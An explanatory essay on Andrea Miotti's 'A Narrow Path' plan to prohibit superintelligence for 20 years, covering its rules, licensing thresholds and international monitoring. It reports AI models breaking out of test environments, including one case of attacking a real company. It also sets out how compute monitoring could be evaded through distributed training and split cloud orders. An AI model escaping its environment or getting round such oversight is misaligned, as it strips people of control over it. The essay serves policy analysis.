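# Andrea Miotti on "A Narrow Path": the 2024 Future of Life Institute Podcast interview and the plan it explains

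## The interview, the plan and the case for a 20-year ban

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan to prohibit superintelligent AI for at least 20 years, set up international institutions to uphold the prohibition, and then develop powerful AI that stays under human control. Andrea Miotti, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge (2024) posted it on 7 October 2024. Miotti founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Later that month, Gus Docker questioned him about the plan for 88 minutes on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. The institute released the episode, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), on 25 October. ControlAI still wants the ban. According to its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four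 countries since November 2024, and more than 125 British lawmakers support the campaign.

The plan has three phases, numbered from zero. Phase 0, safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt at once, strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, stability, adds international bodies so that those measures do not collapse when states compete or when someone defies them. Phase 2, flourishing, uses the time gained to work out the science behind AI that people can control. *A Narrow Path* states that its authors wrote it after looking for another comprehensive plan against extinction from AI and finding none.

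Superintelligence here means AI more capable than any human across a general range of tasks, and possibly than all humans combined. Transformative AI is powerful enough to remake the economy and science but remains a tool under human control. The plan would ban only superintelligence, and the notes to another interview with Miotti, London Futurists' *A narrow path to a good future with AI*, likewise describe the plan as "no anti-AI campaign". Miotti expects that even without superintelligence, machines will take over most labour, and work and education will look completely different within five to ten years. But a system that can do most people's jobs may not be far below one that outperforms any person, and Miotti admits that nobody can yet say where the line between them is, because there is no science of intelligence.

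### The argument for stopping

Miotti starts with the possibility that superintelligence is near. He and his co-authors expect it within 3 to 15 years, or between late 2027 and late 2039 counting from the Future of Life Institute interview. For the early date, he cites a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The late date allows for the possibility that building ever larger models stops bringing gains, while better algorithms continue to bring them for some years. Miotti thinks the exact date matters little. He says in the interview that governments are slow and that even five to ten years is a hard deadline for them. Even if superintelligence took 15 years to arrive, he thinks people would be in trouble unless they had planned for it, because nobody knows how to control it.

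Forecasts from late 2026 cluster near the early end of his range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would choose them over the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to the plan's definition of superintelligence. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest of their own model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%. Geoffrey Irving,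 formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a slightly longer timeline. In an interview that Tom Reed wrote up, he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

These dates move a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's date for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace of the fast scenario their group published in 2025, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Setting a deadline by any one of these numbers would be unwise, but Miotti's range has held up well, and his refusal to rest the case on a date looks sensible.

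On control, Docker asks why the methods that make ChatGPT helpful today wouldn't keep working. The main one at the time of the interview was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. Miotti compares this to raising an animal one doesn't understand, with candy when it behaves well and a stick when it doesn't. The trainer sees the behaviour change but finds out little about what the system has learned inside or what it will do in settings unlike those in training. That is tolerable in a chatbot, but companies are building agents that act on their own. They are also beginning to use AI to build the next AI, and what one generation learned from the ratings may not carry over to the next. Miotti adds that the companies themselves don't expect the method to work for superintelligence.

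Miotti goes further and doubts that the leading companies have a plan at all, which is too strong, at least for 2026. Irving describes them as having broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control. He thinks the plans could work but worries that nobody has a strong argument that they will. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommendation for governments, calls the industry's preparations nowhere near adequate. Irving's milder claim is enough for Miotti's case, because if a failure cannot be undone, the lack of a good argument for safety is already a reason to hold off.

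Miotti argues that even if one company found a solution, it could not make its rivals use it, and one country could not make another use it. Docker points out that worried founders keep starting new AI companies that promise to be more careful, and each new company adds to the race. They have in mind Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. This turns a technical problem into a political one, which is why the plan asks for laws and treaties rather than a research programme alone.

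The argument is weakest in moving from loss of control to extinction. Miotti calls human extinction the default outcome of building superintelligence now, and says at one point that "we will die" and at another that we are quite likely to. But the interview contains little reasoning to show why being unable to control superintelligence would lead to everyone's death. It mostly offers warnings from new Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister. Not knowing how to control a system makes a catastrophe possible, but whether one is likely depends on the system's goals and abilities, which Miotti mostly takes as settled.

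A reader on LessWrong, a web forum where the authors had also posted the plan, checked how well its introduction backs up claims of this sort. The reader took four factual claims, followed the footnotes, and judged two of the four supported:

- The introduction maintains that recent history proves AI can rival humanity. Its footnote leads to a magazine article from 2023 whose writer had given ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. The reader thought the claim probably true and the source no support for it.
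- It reports that companies regard superintelligence as a matter of when, not if. The reader accepted this on the strength of an essay by an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI announcement.
- It appeals to "reasonable" estimates, apparently of what building such AI would cost, without a source. The reader rejected this, while allowing that it could be true.
- It asserts broad agreement that AI could cause extinction. Statements by Sunak, Ursula von der Leyen and Sam Altman, along with two open letters, mostly bear this out. The reader did object that the Gladstone report, another of the sources, falls well short of showing that the US government recognises the danger.

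Another reader then disputed the second verdict, because the Anthropic employee had written in a personal capacity and both sources hedge with words like "could" or "expect". By that stricter standard, only one of the four claims holds up. Four claims from an introduction are a small sample, and the first reader found the text no worse than other advocacy on AI policy. The best-supported claim was that prominent people fear extinction. Miotti also relies on this fact in the interview, but it doesn't establish that their fears are correct.

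### Why 20 years

Docker asks why the ban should last 20 years rather than five or fifty. Miotti gives two reasons. First, with a definite figure, the authors had to ask whether all the measures together would really stop superintelligence for that long. He compares this to working through a mathematical proof, where a general feeling that each measure would help a bit is not enough. Second, institutions take a long time to build. Countries would have to pass laws, agree among themselves, set up new international bodies and lay the foundations of a science, and people tend to underestimate how long such things take. Miotti thinks all this could be done in less than 20 years but wants a margin, and he knows people who find even 20 too short. Docker suggests that the principled answer would be "as long as it takes", with 20 years as a figure for people to rally around, and Miotti agrees.

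So the 20-year figure is a design assumption, like the load an engineer designs a bridge for. Nobody derived it from how fast research on controlling AI is likely to move. That matters because delay can also do harm. In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today and concluded that they would benefit from a pause of a few years at most, since some of them die each year and safe superintelligence might greatly lengthen their lives. The conclusion holds even if the initial danger is 99%, because it depends on how quickly waiting reduces the danger.

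Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and puts rough numbers on the trade-off. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe that ends civilisation. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from uncontrolled AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests one counts. He finds that easy to believe for several years and is less sure about decades. By this reasoning, Miotti's near-certainty of doom makes the first years of a ban easy to justify, but the fifteenth or twentieth needs evidence that research is still lowering the risk. Miotti does not say how anyone would check this, or whether the ban could end early if the science went well.

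*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), is a later proposal whose scenario is subtitled "Plan A". It describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while companies in several countries publish their research and move towards it slowly together. Larsen told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that the aim is to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Miotti's ban would last longer, until at least 2044 if it had begun when he spoke, and he wants it to lead to controllable transformative AI, with superintelligence still ruled out.

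### The charge of authoritarian control

Docker's most serious objection is that an international body able to tell everyone on Earth what they may not build would hold a kind of authoritarian power, and that some people would rather risk superintelligence than accept that danger.

Miotti replies that we already live with such limits. Nobody may build a nuclear or biological weapon in their backyard, and few people feel oppressed by that. The comparison works well within a single country. Carlsmith points out that governments already outlaw some kinds of research, and that an authority can have the power to forbid a product without owning it, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. The comparison also works for the hardware. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and training a leading AI model needs enormous numbers of specialised chips in large buildings,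 which inspectors can find.

It works much less well for ideas. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power of a leader that had stopped would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Over 20 years, the computing power needed would halve 30 times, falling to about a billionth of its starting level. Progress would probably be slower than this, since researchers need computing power for their experiments and a ban would restrict it, though AI that does research could speed it up. Even so, a 20-year ban would have to monitor algorithm research as well as chips. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing such research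 in secret "extremely scary in itself", far worse than inspecting data centres. This is one reason he doubts that pauses lasting decades can hold, though he thinks a few years quite feasible.

Miotti's second reply takes the fear of surveillance seriously. He argues that the further dangerous AI spreads, the more surveillance will be needed to keep people safe. If every house contained something as destructive as a nuclear weapon, people would have to choose between constant monitoring and disaster. He therefore thinks it is better to act while the dangerous systems are in a few places, where governments can control them without intruding on private life. If some AI will be that dangerous, this is a strong reason to start early and to stop companies from releasing their most powerful models for anyone to run.

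The argument is weaker as a defence of a long ban, because it assumes that only a few places will continue to need inspecting. If algorithms keep improving, the amount of computing power that counts as dangerous will have to be lowered year after year, and inspectors who began with giant data centres would move on to smaller and more ordinary machines. A five-year ban might end before that happened, but a 20-year ban might last long enough to need the intrusive monitoring that Miotti hopes to avoid, unless it also slowed research on algorithms.

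Docker's objection is also about who holds power, and Miotti could have given a better answer to it. Carlsmith shares the worry, especially about plans that gather AI development into a single international project, as this one partly does. But an unrestrained race has the same problem. The AI Futures Project expects that if a company managed to control superintelligence, a tiny group, perhaps one person, would command the only such systems in the world for some months. Late in the interview, Miotti says that this technology concentrates power by default, but by then he is talking about transformative AI, and he never uses the point to answer the charge that the ban would be authoritarian.

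## The rules meant to stop superintelligence within each country

Under Phase 0, countries would pass their own laws without waiting for a treaty. Three of its conditions would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can leave the environment their developers put them in, and systems whose limits nobody can state in advance. The fourth would cap AI's general intelligence through licences tied to computing power. ControlAI has since drafted a British bill with the same aim, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in parliament. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict the steps leading to it and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills that individual members bring without government support rarely become law.

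### No AIs improving AIs

Miotti calls this rule necessary because he thinks every other safeguard depends on it. An AI that can improve itself or build a better successor could soon get past any limits a country sets, faster than people could follow. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes the related danger that a model whose goals differ from its developer's could pass those goals on to the models it helps build.

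A ban on all software that improves software would outlaw much ordinary programming, so "A Narrow Path" coins the term "found systems". These are AI systems that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation, as they do with language models, instead of writing them by hand. The rule forbids found systems from improving other found systems. People may still improve AI, and hand-written code may still optimise other hand-written code.

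In the Future of Life Institute interview, Docker tries the rule on some cases. Miotti clearly wants to prevent GPT-4 from helping considerably with the development of GPT-5. Nvidia may use AI to design chips, and an AI company may use it to transcribe meetings. Docker also asks about an OpenAI researcher who gets a language model to write code and then uses the code to improve the company's systems. Miotti doesn't say directly whether the rule would allow this. He says it is a matter of degree, that it becomes more dangerous the more people delegate to a machine they don't understand, and that courts can settle the edge cases.

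One critic on LessWrong thought the rule wasn't worth including. The critic doubted that it would prevent many dangers the other conditions missed, and expected it to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors answered that the found-systems definition confines the rule to a very small share of AI activity. A reader replied that the definition seems to cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, so the rule remains fairly onerous. The reader is right about the definition, but the rule would still let people use ChatGPT for anything except building other AI, so its burden in 2024 would probably have been fairly light.

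AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Research also involves choosing which experiments to run, and there is some evidence, though less, that AI can do this too. IFP, an American think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028.

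It is less clear how much this has sped up AI progress as a whole. IFP notes that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, whereas METR estimates that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before. The November forecasts rest on METR's estimate. The answer hardly matters for Miotti's rule, because a company whose code is mostly written by AI is relying heavily on its current model to develop the next one. Miotti left the case of the researcher who codes with a language model to the courts, but it is no longer an edge case. A strict version of the rule would force every leading company to abandon its current way of working, while a version that exempted these researchers would allow most of what the rule was meant to stop.

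Later events give less support to the critic's worry about unpopularity. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the number later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want to be able to slow down later, but Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for a change of pace now. IFP has suggested one form pacing might take, in which the government would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading the AI they already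 have. AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

Amodei called for an actual slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the 60-day and 14-day waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

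The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they arise because researchers keep using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one is on hold. Under Amodei's proposal, GPT-5 would go unused for two months while GPT-4 kept helping to build GPT-6. Miotti would forbid GPT-4 from helping to build GPT-5 at all.

Some critics want more than this. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that 14 days is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He and many AI industry employees now share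 Miotti's worry about AI that builds AI, but a short wait achieves little of what Miotti wanted from the rule.

### No AIs that can leave their environment

An AI could also escape its limits by leaving the environment where they apply. Miotti compares such limits to a jail cell, which is useless if the prisoner can open the door. He would forbid AI that can break out of its virtual or physical environment, and he puts the burden of proof on AI companies. A company that found this ability in a model would have to remove or constrain it. If it couldn't, Miotti thinks the model shouldn't exist.

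Miotti's example is OpenAI's report that its o1 model got past one of the boundaries around it during testing in 2024, though he acknowledges that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out. He wants outside inspectors to settle such disputes so that companies don't judge themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a clearer case, in which its models had left a test environment and attacked a real company (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

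Docker asks whether the rule is necessary, since companies already have good reasons to prevent this. A hedge fund, for example, would face legal trouble if its trading model went beyond its permissions. Miotti replies that everyone also has an incentive not to go extinct, yet companies that acknowledge the danger are still building the technology. An AI with more access can do more work, so a company may gain in the short run by relaxing the AI's restrictions, and competition adds to the pressure to do so.

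Events in 2026 gave each of them some support. Sam Altman said the July incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, but were also said to be working on more powerful models. Self-interest made the companies react, but it did not prevent the incident and apparently did not stop work on stronger systems.

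Miotti therefore wants binding rules, with liability to strengthen the incentives. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go part of the way. Sponsored by one House member from each party, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down their models. Other lawmakers still rely on the companies to act. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a pace among themselves.

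Out-Law reports that a British taskforce found several ways in which existing English law could hold businesses liable for unintended harm from AI, in some cases regardless of fault. This gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that courts can deal with afterwards. Liability does much less to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Even in a smaller disaster, a company's owners lose no more if the damage is ten times what the company can pay than if it is just enough to bankrupt it. Preventing the dangers Miotti cares about most therefore depends almost entirely on rules that apply before deployment.

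Such rules need to define an AI's environment. An agent with access to someone's email, files and the open web has no obvious boundary. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later brief for legislators, would let a regulator forbid access to outside systems, even when someone has authorised it, if the regulator judges the scope unsafe. That seems workable, but it regulates permissions, whereas Miotti's condition concerns what a system can do. A strict ban on the ability to escape could rule out very useful models, because a model good at finding security flaws for a defender is probably also good at finding a way out. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* seems to accept this loss, since it lists hacking among the capabilities that countries should prohibit.

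### No unbounded AIs

Miotti wants developers to be able to say, before deploying an AI system, what it will and won't be able to do, just as engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before anyone builds it. At present, developers can't do this even after training has finished, and people may still be discovering new abilities a year later. Without this knowledge, he argues, the assumptions behind the other rules fail too. A company can hardly promise that its model won't break out or improve other AI if it doesn't know what the model can do.

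Some systems already meet the standard. A program that looks for cancer won't hack anything if it is trained only on medical images, can produce only text and has no means of running code. AlphaFold is far more powerful, but it only predicts the structure of proteins. Docker suggests that "unbounded" therefore means "general", and that AlphaFold is safe because it is narrow. Miotti disagrees, because he thinks developers could bound a general system, although nobody has done so and it may be impossible for a full superintelligence. They would only have to rule out abilities that a government considers dangerous or illegal, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and wouldn't need a complete list of what the system can do.

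Miotti mentions better tools for understanding what goes on inside a model as one way a developer could show this. More simply, he would accept it as proven if the developer could guarantee that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked chemistry out from everything else it learned.

The second half of that guarantee is the problem. A developer can search the data for chemistry, but the search won't reveal what the model has inferred from related subjects. Removing the data also affects only what the model knows when training ends. An agent with access to the web could look up the missing chemistry during a task, and someone able to train the model further could put it back. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, explains that such additional training can raise a model's abilities with far less computing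 power than the original training took. Leaving out data may still be a useful barrier, especially for a model that works offline and that outsiders can't retrain, but it doesn't provide the kind of proof that a bridge engineer can offer.

It also suits some dangers much better than others. A developer could at least try to cut out chemistry. Breaking out of a computer system and improving other AI both draw on programming, which is one of the main things customers want from a model. Persuasion, another ability Miotti worries about, appears throughout ordinary writing.

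ControlAI's later brief sets a different standard. It calls an AI unbounded if there is no "safety case" for it, meaning a robust argument that the AI won't use the capabilities of concern. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts such arguments into four categories, only one of which is that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. Miotti's cancer scanner and AlphaFold belong in that category. The brief's wording would also allow a model that has a dangerous ability, if its developer could show convincingly that the model won't use it.

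Some loosening of this sort was probably unavoidable. IFP cites research in which available models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, so developers would struggle to argue that today's leading models lack dangerous biological skills. But a developer who argues that a model won't misuse a skill has to predict its behaviour in situations nobody has tested, and Miotti complained that developers can't do this.

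### Licences and the limits of counting compute

The last condition limits the general intelligence of AI systems. Nobody can measure this directly, so the plan uses the computing power used in training as a proxy. Under the proposal in ControlAI's brief, a developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would let it reach the training threshold in a little over three years. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, which would be approved automatically if they didn't significantly increase the model's capabilities. The bans on dangerous capabilities would apply below these thresholds too. A company that broke the bans could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and face prosecution.

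Compute is a sensible place to start. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists its advantages: developers can't train a model without it, they can estimate the amount beforehand, and regulators can verify it afterwards. A threshold also spares small companies and most academics, because leading models need so much compute. But the article recommends using a threshold as a trigger for closer examination, since compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. More compute lowers a model's error rate fairly smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3, an early language model, could barely add or subtract until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tests are scored. Even so, a regulator who knew only the FLOP figure could not have told which versions could do arithmetic.

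Better algorithms make computing power a less reliable guide to a model's capability every year. Miotti's example is the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which gave developers much better performance from the same computing power. At the rate of improvement that Carlsmith cites, a model trained five years from now with just under 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like one that takes more than 10²⁷ today, but it would not need a licence.

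A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the plan does little to slow improvements in algorithms, because Miotti explicitly leaves people free to improve AI as long as found systems don't do it for them. One LessWrong reader called algorithmic progress the plan's primary weakness. A later treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines compute thresholds with a legal ban on research that advances towards superintelligence. That would work better, but it also brings back the problem of policing ideas.

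Docker also raises the problem of inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o1 improves its answers by using more of it, and a threshold for training doesn't count it. If this turns out to be a better way to use chips than training bigger models, a model that needed no training licence might perform like one that did, simply because its owner ran it for longer. *Keep the Future Human*, another proposal for restricting advanced AI, includes an example that limits both training, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a model, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. ControlAI's licence for data centres would apply to some inference too, since a large centre would need it whether it trained models or ran them, but the brief sets no limit on how much computing power a finished model may use.

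Miotti says that inference compute challenges the licensing system without invalidating it. The plan has a second trigger for licensing, a comparison between AIs and remote workers, and its other conditions don't depend on compute. This is a good answer in principle, because an AI that improves other AIs would break the rules however little compute went into training it. But those other conditions have problems too, because the leading companies already use AI to build AI and nobody yet knows how to put provable bounds on a general system. Until that changes, the plan would have to rely on licences much more than Miotti intended.

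## How countries would be held to the ban

A single country that refused to pass the Phase 0 laws, or passed them and cheated, could still build superintelligence and endanger everyone. Phase 1 is meant to prevent this by keeping dangerous AI from spreading and by having an international agency check that countries keep their promises.

### Non-proliferation and open weights

Miotti takes the idea of non-proliferation from nuclear arms control. Each additional country or company with a dangerous AI system raises the chance of misuse or loss of control. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he argues that proliferation also weakens the agreement, because a government that has held back its own developers will question why it should keep doing so if others are rushing ahead.

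Docker asks whether this would restrict open-source AI. Miotti prefers the term "open weights", because most companies that call a model open source release only its trained parameters. Anyone can then run or modify the model, but not rebuild it from scratch. He thinks such releases become untenable above some level of danger, which he doesn't specify, because terrorists could download the model too.

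He has a good case, because a government can order a company to switch off a model on the company's own servers, but it can't recall copies of a released model from thousands of private computers. For the same reason, non-proliferation can only cover future models. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would let people keep using existing models, including near-frontier ones with open weights such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so a country that later broke the treaty would already have a strong model to start from.

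### An atomic energy agency for AI

The plan's monitoring agency, which Miotti calls the International AI Safety Commission, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material into weapons. The commission would track the world's stock of computing power, check that each member licenses its developers and enforces the Phase 0 conditions, and help members monitor one another.

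Miotti thinks this can work because compute is a bit like uranium, a physical resource that inspectors can find. Very few companies can supply the chips. Docker names ASML, which makes the machines that print them; TSMC, which manufactures them; and Nvidia, which designs them.

Miotti cautions that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which stay where people put them and go wrong through misuse or accident. AI companies are building agents that act on their own and can anticipate what their overseers will do, so he would treat these agents more like a foreign adversary than a weapon. This makes the agency's job harder than the IAEA's. Inspectors can still dismantle a hidden bomb when they find it, but they may be too late to stop a finished superintelligence, so they have to detect the training run.

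A more important difference for counting is that the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, about threefold a year on Ho and colleagues' estimate, while the amount of enriched uranium in a bomb hardly changes from one decade to the next. An inspector's count of chips therefore goes out of date even if nobody buys more.

### Inspectors, electricity and chips

Miotti doesn't want governments to wait for better technology before they agree. Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres in person, and they can spot large centres by their electricity use. But electricity use doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to tell the difference.

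Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and others are working on chips that could eventually do some of this work. The chips would check whether a training run is authorised, whether the developer's licence is still valid and how much computing power the run has used. Miotti says this would give far more visibility than nuclear inspectors have. That may be true of future chips, but a large stock of existing chips lacks these controls. The institute's researchers call the technology early-stage and point out that owners of chips nobody has located could decline to update them. They want governments to find the existing chips first, using sales records, power data, informers and surprise inspections.

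Even perfect chips would verify only part of the plan. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses "verification" to cover many kinds of claim about an AI system, including the size of its training run, the safety tests its developer applied and how people use it. Chips can count operations, but an inspector couldn't use that count to determine whether GPT-4 wrote the code for GPT-5, which the plan forbids at any scale.

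### Breakout time

Miotti's most practical proposal, which needs no new technology, is to cap the total computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. Anyone who broke the agreement would then still need a long time to train a forbidden model. In nuclear arms control, the breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Miotti says the AI equivalent would be "a certain number of years", but he gives no figure for the cap.

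As an invented example, suppose a forbidden training run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a data centre is capped at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and its chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed. The centre performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 7.9 years, which would give inspectors plenty of time to notice. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, the run would take about 9.5 months. At a threefold gain each year, that tenfold improvement would take a little over two years.

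Someone could cheat faster by waiting for algorithms to improve. Someone who started at once would finish in 7.9 years. Someone who obeyed the rules for two years and then started would finish in about 2.9 years in total, with an illegal run of less than 11 months. The cap therefore gives much less warning than it first appears to, unless regulators keep lowering it or research slows down.

The example supports a LessWrong reader's criticism that algorithmic progress is the primary weakness of *A Narrow Path*. The reader, who had proposed a different plan in the essay "A Path to Human Autonomy", pointed out that monitoring large data centres doesn't easily block such progress. A cap still helps, because a centre ten times as large would finish ten times as soon, but it becomes less useful as fast as research advances. The draft treaty therefore restricts the research too. The institute's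 researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

### Training across many sites

Docker also asks about a developer who hides an enormous run by spreading it over a hundred data centres. With the same invented figures, a hundred capped centres working together perfectly would finish in 29 days. Even if slow connections wasted nine-tenths of their work, they would need only 9.5 months, so a cap on each centre does little to restrain a developer with a hundred of them.

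Miotti replied in 2024 that such training was very inefficient, because chips have to exchange information constantly and the internet is much slower than the links inside a data centre. He added that sanctions and monitoring would deal with anyone who tried it anyway. His technical argument has since weakened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. These models are small compared with leading ones, and it remains unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier. If they do, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

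The technique also has legitimate uses. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) considers it for Europe, where companies struggle to find enough power and chips at a single site. Developers will probably keep improving it even if no one wants to break a treaty.

Governments could respond by counting the chips each owner and country holds. But a developer could rent from several cloud companies and keep each order below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split their deposits. It could also arrange its own hardware to avoid registration, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the job to intelligence agencies. Lower limits would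 make inspection more intrusive, and a competent adversary might disguise the traffic. These difficulties undermine Miotti's claim that a robust monitoring regime would solve the problem even without special chips, though they don't make monitoring hopeless.

### How low the limits might have to be

The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. ControlAI's proposed licence starts at 10²⁵, so the institute's draft would ban some training runs that ControlAI would allow without a licence.

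Miotti was once closer to the institute's position. In *Taking control* (2023), he and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium starting at 10²⁴ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares this with other proposals, including a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil that would regulate models from 10²¹ FLOP and have countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the figure. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a threshold would be three times too high by its annual review.

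The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its limits are low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. A training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would cost about a million dollars and use less compute than today's leading models did. The institute admits that this limit is still a gamble, since 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough to build superintelligence.

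Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, in one cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters working together perfectly would take about a week. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters this small. Even a treaty much stricter than ControlAI's licences would therefore depend heavily on informers and spies.

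### Cooperation, war or sabotage

Docker doubts that the United States and China would agree to any of this, since international law has no strong means of enforcement. Miotti answers that the alternative to cooperation is war, and that war between these countries means nuclear war. He argues that if countries can't agree to stop superintelligence, one will have to force the others, and he sees no way for a single country to take over the rest without a conflict. He would try cooperation first, and he cites the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning as precedents.

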